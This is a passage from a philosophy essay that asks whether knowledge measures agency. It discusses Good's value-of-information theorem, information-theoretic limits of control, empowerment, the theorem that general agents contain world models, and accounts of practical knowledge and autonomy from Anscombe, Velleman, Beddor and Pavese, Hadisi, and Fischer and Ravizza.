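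A free tip can't lower her best expected payoff, because she can ignore it. Without the tip she has three plans: bet left, bet right or play safe. With it, she can choose any of these three responses to each of two possible tips, so she has nine plans. Three of the nine ignore the tip and have the same payoffs as the original three, so the best of the nine can't be worse than the best of the three.

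Good's proof puts this in general form. Let f(j, k) be what act j contributes to her expected payoff when observation k comes up, which is the act's payoff in each state multiplied by the probability of that state and that observation occurring together. For the 80 per cent tip, the contributions are:

| Act | Tip is "left" | Tip is "right" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet left | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Bet right | 1 | 4 | 5 |
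| Play safe | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If she has to pick one row and stick with it, she can get at most 6. If she can pick the best entry in each column, she gets 4 + 4 = 8. Good's theorem follows from the fact that picking column by column can never give less:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) reaches the theorem through a graph of the chooser's best expected payoff against her probability that the prize is on the left. The line is flat at 6 while that probability is between 0.4 and 0.6, and it rises towards 10 on either side. The 80 per cent tip moves her probability from 0.5 to 0.2 or 0.8, where her expected payoff is 8. The 60 per cent tip moves it only to 0.4 or 0.6, where her expected payoff is still 6. Because the line never bends downwards, a tip that moves her probability to either side can't lower her average payoff.

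The theorem is about what she can expect on average, so following a tip can still leave her worse off. The 80 per cent tip is wrong one time in five, and she then gets 0 when she could have had 6 by ignoring it.

The 60 per cent tip is a problem for the strict version of the epistemic measure claim, on which more knowledge always means more agency. Someone who hears the tip knows more about where the prize is, but she can't expect to do any better. A defender could say that she still has more agency, because she has nine plans instead of three. But a tipster who tossed a coin would also give her nine plans, without giving her any knowledge of where the prize is.

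### Comparing sources of information

Good compares having a source of information with not having it. David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for every decision anyone might face exactly when you could imitate the second by adding noise to the first. If you reverse a third of the 80 per cent tipster's tips at random, for example, you get tips that are right 60 per cent of the time, so nobody has reason to prefer the 60 per cent tipster. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) showed that several ways of comparing sources agree, and extended the result to sources with infinitely many possible outcomes. Pruss (2025) describes an equivalent test that compares the probabilities you might hold after consulting each source. The better source must spread them at least as widely, in a sense that mathematicians call convex domination.

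Many pairs of sources fail the condition in both directions. Suppose there are two tests for wild mushrooms, half of which are poisonous. The cautious test never passes a poisonous mushroom, but it rejects half the edible ones. The lenient test never rejects an edible mushroom, but it passes half the poisonous ones. Someone who wants to eat the mushrooms needs the cautious test, because a third of those that pass the lenient test are poisonous. A toxicologist who needs a specimen that is certainly poisonous needs the lenient test, because it rejects only poisonous mushrooms.

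Blackwell's ordering does not determine who knows more about the mushrooms, the person with the cautious test or the person with the lenient one, because each is better equipped for a different purpose. Defenders of the epistemic measure claim already had to weigh knowledge of the world against knowledge of oneself. The mushroom example shows that the same difficulty arises within a single yes-or-no question about the world.

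### Where the guarantee fails

In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow set out what Good's proof assumes. The chooser maximises her expected payoff. She revises her probabilities by conditionalisation, which means that her new probability for anything is her old probability for it given what she has learned. She knows in advance that she will do both. Making the observation doesn't itself lower her payoff or affect any event on which the success of her acts depends.

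Information usually costs something. If the 80 per cent tip costs 3, buying it leaves the chooser with an expected payoff of 5, so she should play safe instead. *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?* (Heesen 2013) analyses someone who can buy pieces of evidence one at a time before deciding whether a claim is true. The best policy is to buy little, unless a mistake would be very expensive compared with the evidence. So a person who stops inquiring early may be choosing better than one who keeps learning.

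The violinist who loses his confidence breaks a different assumption, because the news itself changes whether he can play.

The same assumption can also fail because of how other people react. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their crops, with equal probability for each. Each crop is worth 100. They can agree beforehand to share whatever survives, which guarantees each of them 50, and both prefer this to an even chance of 100 or nothing. If a perfect forecast reaches them both before they sign, the lucky farmer will refuse to share and the other will get nothing. Before hearing the forecast, both farmers should therefore prefer not to receive it, even though it is free and accurate.

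If only one farmer had heard the forecast, in secret, he would have gained from it, since he could have signed if the hail was going to hit him and refused if it wasn't. The harm comes from his neighbour also knowing it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the philosopher Brian Skyrms with the general point that Good's guarantee fails in games, where one player's acts can change how likely the relevant states are. Your knowledge can harm you even if a rival doesn't share it but only knows that you have it. A bank clerk who doesn't know the code to the safe is no use to a robber, but if she knows it and he knows that she does, he has a reason to threaten her.

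Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample involves no rival. A clock has one hand and no markings, and the hand can point in any of sixty directions, numbered 0 to 59. By looking, you can narrow its position only to the true one and its two neighbours. For 60 cents you can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. Before you look, each bet has a 50% chance of winning, so you buy neither. Suppose you look and the hand is at 53. You are left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. You would buy the losing bet wherever the hand was, so you can work out in advance that looking will cost you 60 cents.

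You could infer that the hand is in the middle only if you knew that your glance had left open exactly 52, 53 and 54, and Ahmed and Salow think that such inexact eyesight doesn't tell you that. They grant that this is controversial, because it is natural to think that people can always tell what their evidence is. You might also think the middle position likeliest, and then you would bet correctly. The example may well be wrong about eyesight, but it shows that Good's chooser benefits from what she learns partly because she has a kind of self-knowledge: she knows what she has learned.

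### How much control a bit of information allows

The value of a tip depends on the payoffs. One can measure control without payoffs by how far an agent can narrow down what happens. Entropy measures how much there is to narrow down. If a system's possible states have probabilities p, its entropy is −Σ p log₂ p bits, so a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off has an entropy of one bit, and a lamp that is certainly off has none.

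Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two kinds of controller. An open-loop controller acts without observing the system, like a sprinkler on a timer. A closed-loop controller observes it and acts accordingly, like a thermostat. They prove that

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

where ΔH(open) is the most entropy an open-loop controller can remove, ΔH(closed) is what a closed-loop controller removes, and I is the information it has gathered about the system's state. Each bit of information is therefore worth at most one extra bit of control.

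Suppose the lamp is in a sealed room, and a button outside switches it on if it is off and off if it is on. If you can't see the lamp, it is still equally likely to be on or off after you press the button. If you know its state, you can make sure that it is off, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy. A meter that is right 80 per cent of the time gives you about 0.28 bits and lets you keep the lamp off 80 per cent of the time, which removes the same 0.28 bits of entropy. A meter that is right 60 per cent of the time gives you about 0.03 bits and therefore a little control, even though a tip of the same accuracy was worth nothing to the woman with the boxes.

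*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, defines ΔH(open) as the most uncertainty that any fixed action could remove from any starting distribution. This definition makes the bound easy to derive. When a controller gathers I bits of information about the system, the average uncertainty about the system falls by I bits. After any particular reading, the controller takes a fixed action, which can remove at most a further ΔH(open). The controller can therefore reduce uncertainty by at most ΔH(open) + I in total.

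Both terms matter for the epistemic measure claim, because two people with the same information can have very different amounts of control. The information limits only how much control it can add to what they could achieve without it. If the lamp also has a cord that always turns it off, you can remove the whole bit of entropy without knowing whether it is on. If it has neither cord nor button, you can know its state perfectly and still control nothing, like the woman who learns that she has the Huntington's gene.

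Control sometimes requires information. Touchette and Lloyd apply their bound to chaotic systems, in which small errors grow. If the error at least doubles at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gain at least one bit of information per step from measurement just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

A system can have low entropy without being in the state you want. A lamp that is stuck off has as little entropy as one that is stuck on. Touchette and Lloyd claim only that control requires the ability to limit entropy. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to more general cost functions. But we still can't tell from the number of bits whether someone has the information she needs. The two mushroom tests each provide about 0.31 bits, but only one is useful for deciding what to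 eat.

### Empowerment and the prisoner's door code

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of potential control called empowerment. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity is the most information a channel can carry from sender to receiver. Here the agent sends by acting and receives by sensing. Empowerment is therefore the maximum mutual information I(A; S) over all ways of choosing the actions A, where S is the later sensor reading.

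Where chance plays no part, an agent's empowerment depends on how many different outcomes it can bring about in a given number of steps. An agent that can reach any of eight rooms, and can tell them apart, has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) points out that in a world without chance, an agent that maximises its empowerment moves to wherever it can reach the most future states. Empowerment measures what the agent *could* do, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) stresses that the agent need not actually choose its actions in the way that achieves the maximum.

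Suppose two prisoners are in identical cells. Each door has a keypad with a four-digit code, and each prisoner gets one try. Only one of them knows the code. Each can physically bring about two outcomes, an open door or a shut one, so each has one bit of empowerment. The calculation includes every code a prisoner could enter, even if the prisoner doesn't know which one is right. But the prisoner who knows the code can walk out, while the other has a one in ten thousand chance of guessing it.

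This result depends on treating the actual code as fixed. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes empowerment calculated for a particular state of the world from a general kind averaged over possible states. If we average over all the codes the door might have, every entry has the same chance of opening it, so the choice of entry makes no difference and empowerment falls to zero. That describes the ignorant prisoner's situation better. To describe the other prisoner, we would have to let his entry vary with the code. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on what has happened so far. But that calculation still searches over every policy a person could follow and doesn't predict which one she will follow.

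Empowerment can measure either the outcomes within an agent's physical reach or those it could select given some information, and whoever calculates it has to choose which. MacDermott and colleagues sensibly list an agent's influence, for which they suggest channel capacity as one measure, separately from the information it has about its surroundings.

Political philosophers who measure freedom face a similar choice about whether ignorance of an option makes a person less free. Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), and Matthew Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), both argue that we can measure how free a person is overall by what she is able to do without other people preventing her.

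Both prisoners lack some freedom, but only the one without the code lacks the ability to leave. The prisoner who wrongly believes that her unlocked cell is locked would get out if she pushed the door, but she has no reason to try. The prisoner without the code can enter any four digits she likes, but she would almost certainly fail, because she could get out only by a lucky guess. Her ignorance is part of what makes her unable to leave, and a warder who keeps the code from her confines her as effectively as he would with a bolt.

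How much ignorance matters also depends on the rest of the situation. If the keypad allowed unlimited tries and each took five seconds, the prisoner who doesn't know the code could try all ten thousand possibilities in about fourteen hours and get out. With one try, though, the only knowledge that matters is the code. A prisoner who has memorised only the code can leave, while one who has read every book in the prison library but doesn't know the code stays in her cell, although she knows far more.

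### Why general competence requires a model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of how its surroundings work. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require internal representations because the world is its own best model.

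The theorem assumes a simple environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the chance that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

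A world model, in this setting, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe how a competent agent responds to different goals can work out such an estimate, P̂, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If an event has a true probability of one half and an agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent, the agent's error is at most about 0.11 when it is competent up to depth 51, and at most about 0.01 when it is competent up to depth 5,001. The agent can know much less about rare events, because a small absolute error may still be many times larger than a tiny probability.

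The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a lever gives a rat a food pellet 30 per cent of the time. We ask the rat to pull it ten times and get either at most r pellets or more than r, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. When r is 2, a competent rat chooses "more than 2", which has a 62 per cent chance. When r is 3, it switches to "at most 3", which has a 65 per cent chance. We can infer from where it switches that the lever gives a pellet about 30 per cent of the time, even if the rat has never thought about probabilities. More pulls make the estimate more precise.

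The result depends on the requirement to plan ahead. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve in a single step even though nobody can recover any of the probabilities from its behaviour. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, not how good it is.

Real agents are often very good at some goals and very bad at others, which violates the theorem's assumption about failure rates. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with twenty states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models the researchers recovered were still fairly accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became competent at deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the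 state and to agents that act partly at random and have a failure rate below one half. It also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues is the best formal support for a link between knowledge and agency, at least if agency means being able to achieve goals. They prove that an agent's behaviour must encode more accurate information about its environment as the agent becomes competent at deeper goals. They don't claim that the agent uses this information to plan, or that it knows anything in a philosopher's sense. The theorem doesn't bear on autonomy, since the agent pursues whatever goal somebody gives it.

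If an agent reliably achieves deep goals, the theorem lets us infer that it has information about how its world works, but we can't infer from that information alone that an agent will achieve anything. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent might have learned a good world model and still do badly because it makes mistakes in planning. An accurate model contains enough information to work out a good policy for any well-defined goal, but the agent still has to work out that policy and carry it out. A chess student can know every rule, and so exactly what each move does to the board, and still lose to an opponent who looks three moves ahead.

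## Theories that make agency a kind of knowledge

The chess student who loses despite knowing every rule has knowledge of how the game works. As she reaches across the board, she also knows that she is moving her bishop to threaten a rook. Several philosophers have argued that this second kind of knowledge, of what one is doing, makes a movement an intentional action. If they are right, knowledge is part of agency and not just evidence of it, as the epistemic measure claim requires.

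### Anscombe on practical knowledge

Anscombe (1957) argues in *Intention* that an action is intentional when a certain question "Why?" applies to it, the one that asks for the agent's reasons. The question doesn't apply if the agent didn't know he was doing the thing. If you ask a man why he is sawing a plank and he sincerely answers that he didn't know he was, he wasn't sawing it intentionally. An agent may also know what he is doing under one description and not another. If the man knows that he is sawing a plank but not that it belongs to his neighbour, he saws a plank intentionally but saws his neighbour's plank unintentionally.

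Anscombe holds that an agent knows what he is doing without observing himself, and she calls this knowledge practical. Her best-known example is a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists include butter but the basket contains margarine, the detective has made a mistake in his record and should change it, while the shopper has made a mistake in his shopping, which changing his list would not correct. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe uses the shopper's list as a model of practical thought and the detective's as a model of ordinary, "speculative" thought.

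Schwenkler's *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"* explains how practical knowledge could be "the cause of what it understands", a phrase Anscombe takes from Thomas Aquinas. For example, Vashti moves her hand to crack an egg, to make a soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. Moving her hand and making breakfast belong to one action because she understands the first as a means to the second. Nothing in the movement itself connects it with breakfast. Frey (2023) likewise argues that the agent's practical thought and reasoning constitute the structure of a typical intentional action.

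Anscombe makes knowledge necessary for intentional action, but she doesn't make it sufficient. She imagines a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it will poison the people inside, and who says that he didn't care about that and was only doing his job. He knows that he is poisoning them. If what he says is true, he still isn't poisoning them intentionally in her sense, because it is no part of his reason for pumping. (She doubts that a man can settle what his intentions are just by saying so.)

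She also discusses a man who directs a building project without seeing it. If his builders ignore him and put the door in the wrong wall, what does he know? Many readers have taken her to mean that his knowledge is in some way independent of what the builders do. Ozaltun argues that they misread her and that practical knowledge is knowledge of what actually happens. On this reading, whether someone has practical knowledge depends partly on whether what they intend happens.

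### Velleman on making sense of oneself

David Velleman argues in *The Possibility of Practical Reason* that action has a constitutive aim, meaning an aim that a person must have to be acting at all. Football also has one, since players must be trying to score more goals than the other side. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) writes that an agent wants to know what he is doing, in terms that also explain why he is doing it. He achieves this by doing nothing until he knows what he is going to do. Since he is inclined to do what he thinks he will do, thinking he will do something helps make it true that he will.

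Velleman illustrates the point by imagining his critic Jonathan Dancy shopping for shoes. "Buying shoes I don't need" accurately describes what Dancy is doing, but it doesn't help explain why anyone would do it, so it counts as a reason against buying them. A reason in favour would make the purchase easier to explain.

People often find their worst habits the easiest to explain, which is a problem for Velleman's theory. A man who has shouted at his brother every Christmas for twenty years will find another row intelligible, and might be baffled to find himself staying calm. Velleman could answer that the man must also make sense of his wish to change. But nothing guarantees that the wish counts for more than twenty years of habit. If it doesn't, shouting will make the most sense to him, even though he governs himself worst when he does it.

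Velleman allows that behaviour can resemble paradigm cases of action more or less closely, and he thinks that how close it must come to count as action depends on the context, including what is at stake. But these degrees of resemblance aren't degrees of knowledge. On his view, an agent who aims at self-understanding and gets little of it may still be acting in the full sense, just as a losing team has played football as much as the winners have.

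### Control as a kind of knowledge

Beddor and Pavese propose an epistemic theory of control in *Practical Knowledge without Luminosity*. On their theory, someone is in control of doing something if and only if she knows that she is doing it, and knows this by exercising her knowledge of how to do it. They introduce the theory with an example from Gilbert Ryle, in which a clown tumbles down steps for his audience and a clumsy man tumbles down them by accident. Only the clown is in control, because although the clumsy man may well realise halfway down that he is tumbling, he doesn't learn it by using any skill at tumbling.

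The theory also handles a standard puzzle about intentions that cause the intended result by accident. A philosopher intends to knock over his glass to distract a commentator. The thought upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass to the floor. His intention caused the result he intended, but he didn't knock the glass over intentionally. Beddor and Pavese explain that this is because, even if he notices what his hand is doing, he doesn't know it by exercising his knowledge of how to knock over a glass.

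Beddor and Pavese use an example to argue that acting intentionally requires knowledge, not just a well-founded true belief. Artemis, the goddess of hunting, shoots at what looks like a deer. It is a papier mâché model, but a real deer is standing behind it, and her arrow passes through the model and hits the deer. She believed with good reason that she was shooting a deer, and she was. But she hit it by luck, so they conclude that she didn't shoot it intentionally.

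Juan Piñeros Glasscock has argued that someone can act intentionally without knowing it. In his example, Sisyphus has to mop the floors of the Underworld with river water that is clean at noon and filthy by midnight. Suppose that whenever he is cleaning intentionally, he knows that he is. Suppose also that he can know this only if it will still be true a moment later, since otherwise he could too easily have been wrong. He is cleaning intentionally at noon, so he knows it, so he is still doing it a moment later, and he knows it then as well. Repeating this step leads to the conclusion that he is still cleaning intentionally at midnight, which is false because by then he is only spreading filth.

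Beddor and Pavese avoid the argument by requiring less self-knowledge. Sisyphus needs to know that he is *cleaning*, not that he is cleaning *intentionally*. At some point he is still cleaning but no longer knows it, so he is no longer cleaning intentionally, which blocks the argument. They must also deny that there is any type of action that is always intentional when performed, since the argument would start again for such an action. Anscombe thought that greeting someone was one. Beddor and Pavese reply with a case in which a taxi driver lies to a traveller about the local custom, and the traveller also confuses his left hand with his right. The two errors cancel out, and he greets an acquaintance correctly by accident. Given this case, their denial seems reasonable.

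### Hadisi's three levels

This theory sorts actions into those under the agent's control and those that aren't. Reza Hadisi turns it into a scale. Hadisi (2024), in *Autonomy as Practical Understanding*, assumes, without trying to defend it, a view called strong cognitivism, on which an intention simply is a cognitive state. It can represent what the agent is doing accurately or inaccurately, which a desire can't. He then distinguishes three levels:

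| What the agent has | How she acts | Making tea |
|---|---|---|
| True practical belief | Voluntarily | She rightly believes she is making tea, but is right about most of the details by luck |
| Practical knowledge | Intentionally | She knows that she is boiling water to make tea to take a break, and knows how |
| Practical understanding | Autonomously | She also grasps how the break serves what she values, and would adapt if things changed |

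Each level comes in degrees. Hadisi offers three kinds of evidence that people treat "intentional" as a matter of degree. When psychologists ask people whether actions are intentional, they get graded answers. Phrases like "very intentional" and "less intentional" are easy to find online. And in Canadian law, "wilful" refers to a relatively high level of guilty mind, and American newspapers describe crimes as "completely intentional".

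Hadisi himself warns that the psychological studies don't always separate degrees of intentionality from degrees of confidence. Someone who marks an action 5 out of 7 may mean that it was fairly intentional, or that she is fairly sure it was intentional. The other evidence isn't much better. People who say they are being "very intentional" about their friendships usually mean they think about them a lot. We may also say "completely" only to rule out doubt, as when we call a story completely true.

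His main argument, which doesn't depend on usage, starts from the claim that an action is intentional to the degree that the agent controls it. Someone who jumps up and down on hearing that she has won the lottery has less control over what she does than someone who resigns from her job after long deliberation. He then claims that, when nobody is forcing her, the agent's control consists in her practical cognition of what she is doing and how she is doing it.

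Hadisi supports this claim with cases in which people are wrong, to different degrees, about what they are doing. At one extreme, a man who has taken a strange pill thinks he is making tea at home when he is throwing bananas at strangers in a park. He has no control over what he is doing, and hardly any of it is intentional. A middle case, from Thomas Nagel, is someone who puts a coin into a pencil sharpener whenever he wants a can of drink. He knows that he is inserting a coin and how to do it, but he is badly wrong about what it will achieve. Hadisi concludes that this person acts intentionally to a degree, but that we can't find the degree by counting true beliefs, because some matter more to the action than others.

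Autonomy needs more than practical knowledge because it involves the agent's values. To have practical understanding, an agent must grasp how her action depends on her other actions, intentions and values, and this must shape how she would respond to changes. A woman who drinks tea for her mental health instead of watching the news will buy more if she runs out. Hadisi says that actions can be responsive with "more or less sensitivity and vigor", and to more or fewer of the agent's values. A woman who would stop for tea to avoid overwork but never for her mental health acts less autonomously than she could.

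Sensitivity, vigour and the range of values could easily vary independently. One person may respond a little to everything she values, while another responds strongly to two things and ignores the rest. Hadisi doesn't explain how to combine these, and he allows that an action may be more intentional with respect to one of the agent's ends than another. So even if autonomy consists of understanding, it may not have a single scale.

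A critic might also object that someone could have acquired her understanding through brainwashing. Hadisi replies with two cases. In one, scientists control everything Mary hears but tell her only truths, and he thinks they have simply taught her well. In the other, Tommy grew up on racist propaganda and gives money to a racist group, partly because he falsely believes this will help the economy. His mistakes about what he is doing make his action less than fully autonomous, but he still promotes violence intentionally and is to blame for it.

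This reply works because Tommy has his facts wrong, but a woman whom a cult has skilfully manipulated may have all of hers right. She values serving the leader, she knows that washing his car serves him, and she would find another bucket if hers broke. Hadisi leaves open whether practical understanding concerns what is valuable to the agent or what is really valuable. If it concerns what is valuable to her, she seems fully autonomous, although her values are hardly her own. If it concerns what is really valuable, Hadisi can deny that she is fully autonomous, but then nobody who is wrong about values can act with full autonomy.

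### The terrorist who acts against his own judgement

In Hadisi's example, Tony belongs to a terrorist organisation and has decided, after careful thought, that he ought to leave. He is looking for a new job and new friends. Then he receives an order to attack civilians, gives in to his desire to hurt his opponents, and carries out the attack while still judging that he shouldn't. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will.

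Hadisi wants a theory of autonomy that doesn't excuse Tony. The attack is Tony's own act and shows something bad about his character, even though he governs himself only partially in carrying it out. The three levels allow this, and the result seems right. Tony knows what he is doing and how to do it, so the attack is intentional, but it isn't fully autonomous, because it doesn't reflect his values as a whole.

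But suppose Tara has the same history as Tony and has reached the same judgement. If you asked them the night before, both would explain equally well why the attack would betray everything they now care about. When the order comes, Tara refuses. On Hadisi's definition, understanding is practical only if it determines how the agent is disposed to act. Only Tara's does, so Tony has less practical understanding, even though she has grasped no fact about the attack or about Tony that he has missed.

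Tony and Tara are like the two equally informed doctors, only one of whom can stop smoking. Spinoza could at least appeal to his theory that every passion is a confused idea. Hadisi can say that knowledge often shows itself in conduct, and that someone who can recite the steps of a waltz but can't dance it doesn't understand the waltz as a dancer does. That is fair, but his "practical understanding" then combines what a person grasps with how much it governs her conduct, and Tony and Tara differ only in how much it governs theirs. A scale that includes self-control will measure autonomy better than one that doesn't, but it isn't a scale of knowledge.

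Hadisi says that practical understanding is necessary for autonomy and constitutes it, provided that nothing such as outside coercion interferes. He does not claim that understanding is sufficient, and two people with equal understanding can differ in autonomy if somebody is forcing one of them.

### The carbon copier

In Donald Davidson's best-known objection, a man writes on a stack of paper with carbon sheets between the pages, which transfer the marks to the pages below. He presses hard, intending to make ten legible copies, but doubts that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the man does succeed, he makes the ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor believes that he is making them. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (2022) notes that the case might persuade someone that practical knowledge has no significant role in explaining intentional action.

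Cognitivists have answered in three ways. Some deny that the man makes the copies intentionally, because he isn't checking what he is doing and so lacks the right sort of control. Beddor and Pavese mention this answer but also concede that he may need to know only that he is doing something that might produce ten copies, such as pressing hard, as long as he knows this by exercising his knowledge of how to make them. Hadisi points out that the man knows a great deal about what he is doing, including that he is trying to make ten copies and using a pen to do it. Hadisi concludes that his copying is intentional to a large degree, and would be more so if he knew that he was succeeding.

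Hadisi's answer is attractive because it explains why people disagree about the case. But suppose a camera shows the man the tenth sheet as he writes, and he is already pressing as hard as he can. He now knows whether he is succeeding, but he can't use the knowledge, just as you can't control the lamp in the sealed room if it has no cord or button. It is hard to believe that the camera makes his copying more intentional. If he could press harder whenever the tenth sheet looked faint, he would have more control. Beddor and Pavese rightly say that people can't correct what they are doing unless they know what it is, but people also have to be able to correct it.

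Alfred Mele and Paul Moser imagine a man named Fred alone in the control room of a nuclear reactor that is about to explode. Only a ten-digit code will shut it down. Fred doesn't know the code, but he types the first ten digits that come into his head and gets it right, against odds of ten billion to one. Neither Fred nor the copier knows that he is succeeding, but the copier knows how to make ten copies, while Fred doesn't know how to enter the right code. Beddor and Pavese conclude that Fred doesn't enter it intentionally. Hadisi thinks that Fred prevents the disaster intentionally to a degree, since he knows what he is trying to achieve and that he has to type ten digits. But a man who knew exactly as much and typed ten wrong digits would have had no less control than Fred, so Beddor and Pavese have the better account of entering the code.

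The difference between the two men, then, is know-how. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. If it is partly an ability that no set of facts could give you, the epistemic theory of control already includes an ability, which it calls knowledge. Pavese hopes to explain both intentional action and control entirely in terms of practical knowledge, which depends on treating know-how as a kind of knowledge in the relevant sense.

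Schwenkler is sympathetic to Anscombe but argues that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that she is doing it. God's knowledge could create its object from nothing, he says, but human agents have to work with existing materials, which can fail without the agents noticing. He still holds that practical knowledge is special because it guides what the agent does.

### Experts who cannot say how they do it

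A concert pianist can tell you which piece she is playing, but perhaps not what her fourth finger does in the twelfth bar. Yet she has far more control over that finger than a beginner who is thinking about it. This seems to be a problem for anyone who identifies control with knowledge, especially since Pavese and Beddor hold that everything people do skilfully is intentional.

The cognitivists reply that knowledge needn't be conscious. Beddor and Pavese say that a skilled athlete may be implicitly aware of her movements. Hadisi says that some habits are intelligent because they reflect what the agent knows, and that experts have so much control because they don't need to make an effort to guide each movement.

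We need some evidence of this implicit knowledge besides the control it is supposed to explain. If the only sign that the pianist knows what her finger is doing is that the right notes come out, then saying "she knows" just repeats that she is in control. The reply is convincing when there is other evidence, as there often is. She notices at once when the finger lands badly, she can play the passage slowly and alter it, and she can show a pupil where he is going wrong.

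Treating control as a kind of knowledge also changes what the scale measures. A musicologist may be able to write down the fingering for every bar of a piano piece and still be unable to play it. Compared with a pianist who can play it, he has more knowledge he can put into words but much less control. If control is knowledge, asking people questions will miss most of it.

### Control and knowledge as conditions of responsibility

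Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two separate conditions for holding someone responsible, that she controlled what she did and that she knew what she was doing. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who explain control in terms of responsiveness to reasons, treat the conditions as separate. Hadisi thinks they are the same condition when there is no coercion, though he agrees that someone whose arm the wind has blown into a bystander isn't acting at all.

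A nurse might correctly give an injection from a vial that a pharmacist has mislabelled, and so poison her patient. On the usual view, she was in control but her ignorance excuses her. The cognitivist can say that people control their actions only under some descriptions, so she controlled giving the injection but not poisoning the patient. This explains the excuse at least as well, and it requires only control for responsibility, where the usual view requires both control and knowledge.

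The cognitivist has a harder time with knowledge that comes without control. A skilled driver on black ice knows that she is sliding into a parked van. Beddor and Pavese can say that her knowledge doesn't come from exercising any knowledge of how to hit vans, and Hadisi can say that it isn't practical knowledge. Both are right, but the reason her knowledge isn't practical is that she has lost control of the car. So even if control and practical knowledge always go together, it doesn't follow that knowledge is the more basic of the two.

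Beddor and Pavese also appeal to the American Model Penal Code, which treats acting knowingly as a mark of culpability. But the same section accepts recklessness or even negligence as enough for some offences. A father who forgets that his child is in a hot car doesn't know what he is doing to her, and a court may still convict him. Responsibility therefore can't depend only on what a person knew at the time, although a cognitivist can fairly reply that his theory is about intentional action, not everything we can blame people for.

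### Knowing what one is doing and knowing about the world

Anscombe's detective may know far more than the man he is following, including what every item costs, which brand of butter is in stock and what the man bought last week. This extra knowledge doesn't make the detective the one shopping, and the man's shopping is no less intentional because he lacks it.

Some knowledge of the world does matter, as the man with the pencil sharpener shows. To know what you are doing, you have to know enough about how your means lead to your ends. But Hadisi counts only knowledge that bears on the action. A gardener who knows when and how to prune her roses prunes them just as intentionally as a botanist who also knows the chemistry of the sap. Ranking the two women by general knowledge would put the botanist first, but it wouldn't show who had more control over the roses.

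One kind of knowledge can increase while the other decreases. The violinist who learns that his confidence came from a pill knows more about himself, but he can no longer play the concerto, so he loses the practical knowledge he had while playing it. Monotonicity fails for knowledge in general, but it holds for practical knowledge, at least on Hadisi's theory, because he defines control in terms of that knowledge.

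Learning about the world usually increases the *number* of things a person can do intentionally. A woman who studies chemistry becomes able to make soap on purpose, but she doesn't boil an egg any more intentionally than before. Hadisi grades actions, not agents, so his scale doesn't measure this connection between epistemic capacity and agency. Comparing agents would require deciding whether a person who does three things with full practical knowledge has more agency than one who does thirty things half understanding them.

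## Degrees of responsiveness to reasons

Hadisi's practical understanding combines what a person grasps with how far it governs her conduct. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza separate the two in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that moral responsibility requires control, which they explain as responsiveness to reasons. This consists of receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Fischer and Ravizza describe the minimum responsiveness that responsibility requires, and other philosophers have since tried to turn their account into a scale. These philosophers aim to measure responsibility through control, so their scales also bear on agency in the demanding sense of acting for reasons.

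### The minimum

An action comes from some mechanism in the agent, such as ordinary deliberation or a compulsion. Fischer and Ravizza hold this mechanism fixed and ask what the agent would do in other situations. To count as responsive to reasons, she must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that an observer who knew her values and beliefs could understand. She must also act differently in at least one possible situation where she has a sufficient reason to do so.

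Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate the requirement that a person's recognition of reasons follow a pattern. In their example, a man sees the $1,000 price of a Super Bowl ticket as a reason not to buy it. If he saw no such reason at $1,001 or $5,000, he wouldn't have grasped what is wrong with paying $1,000.

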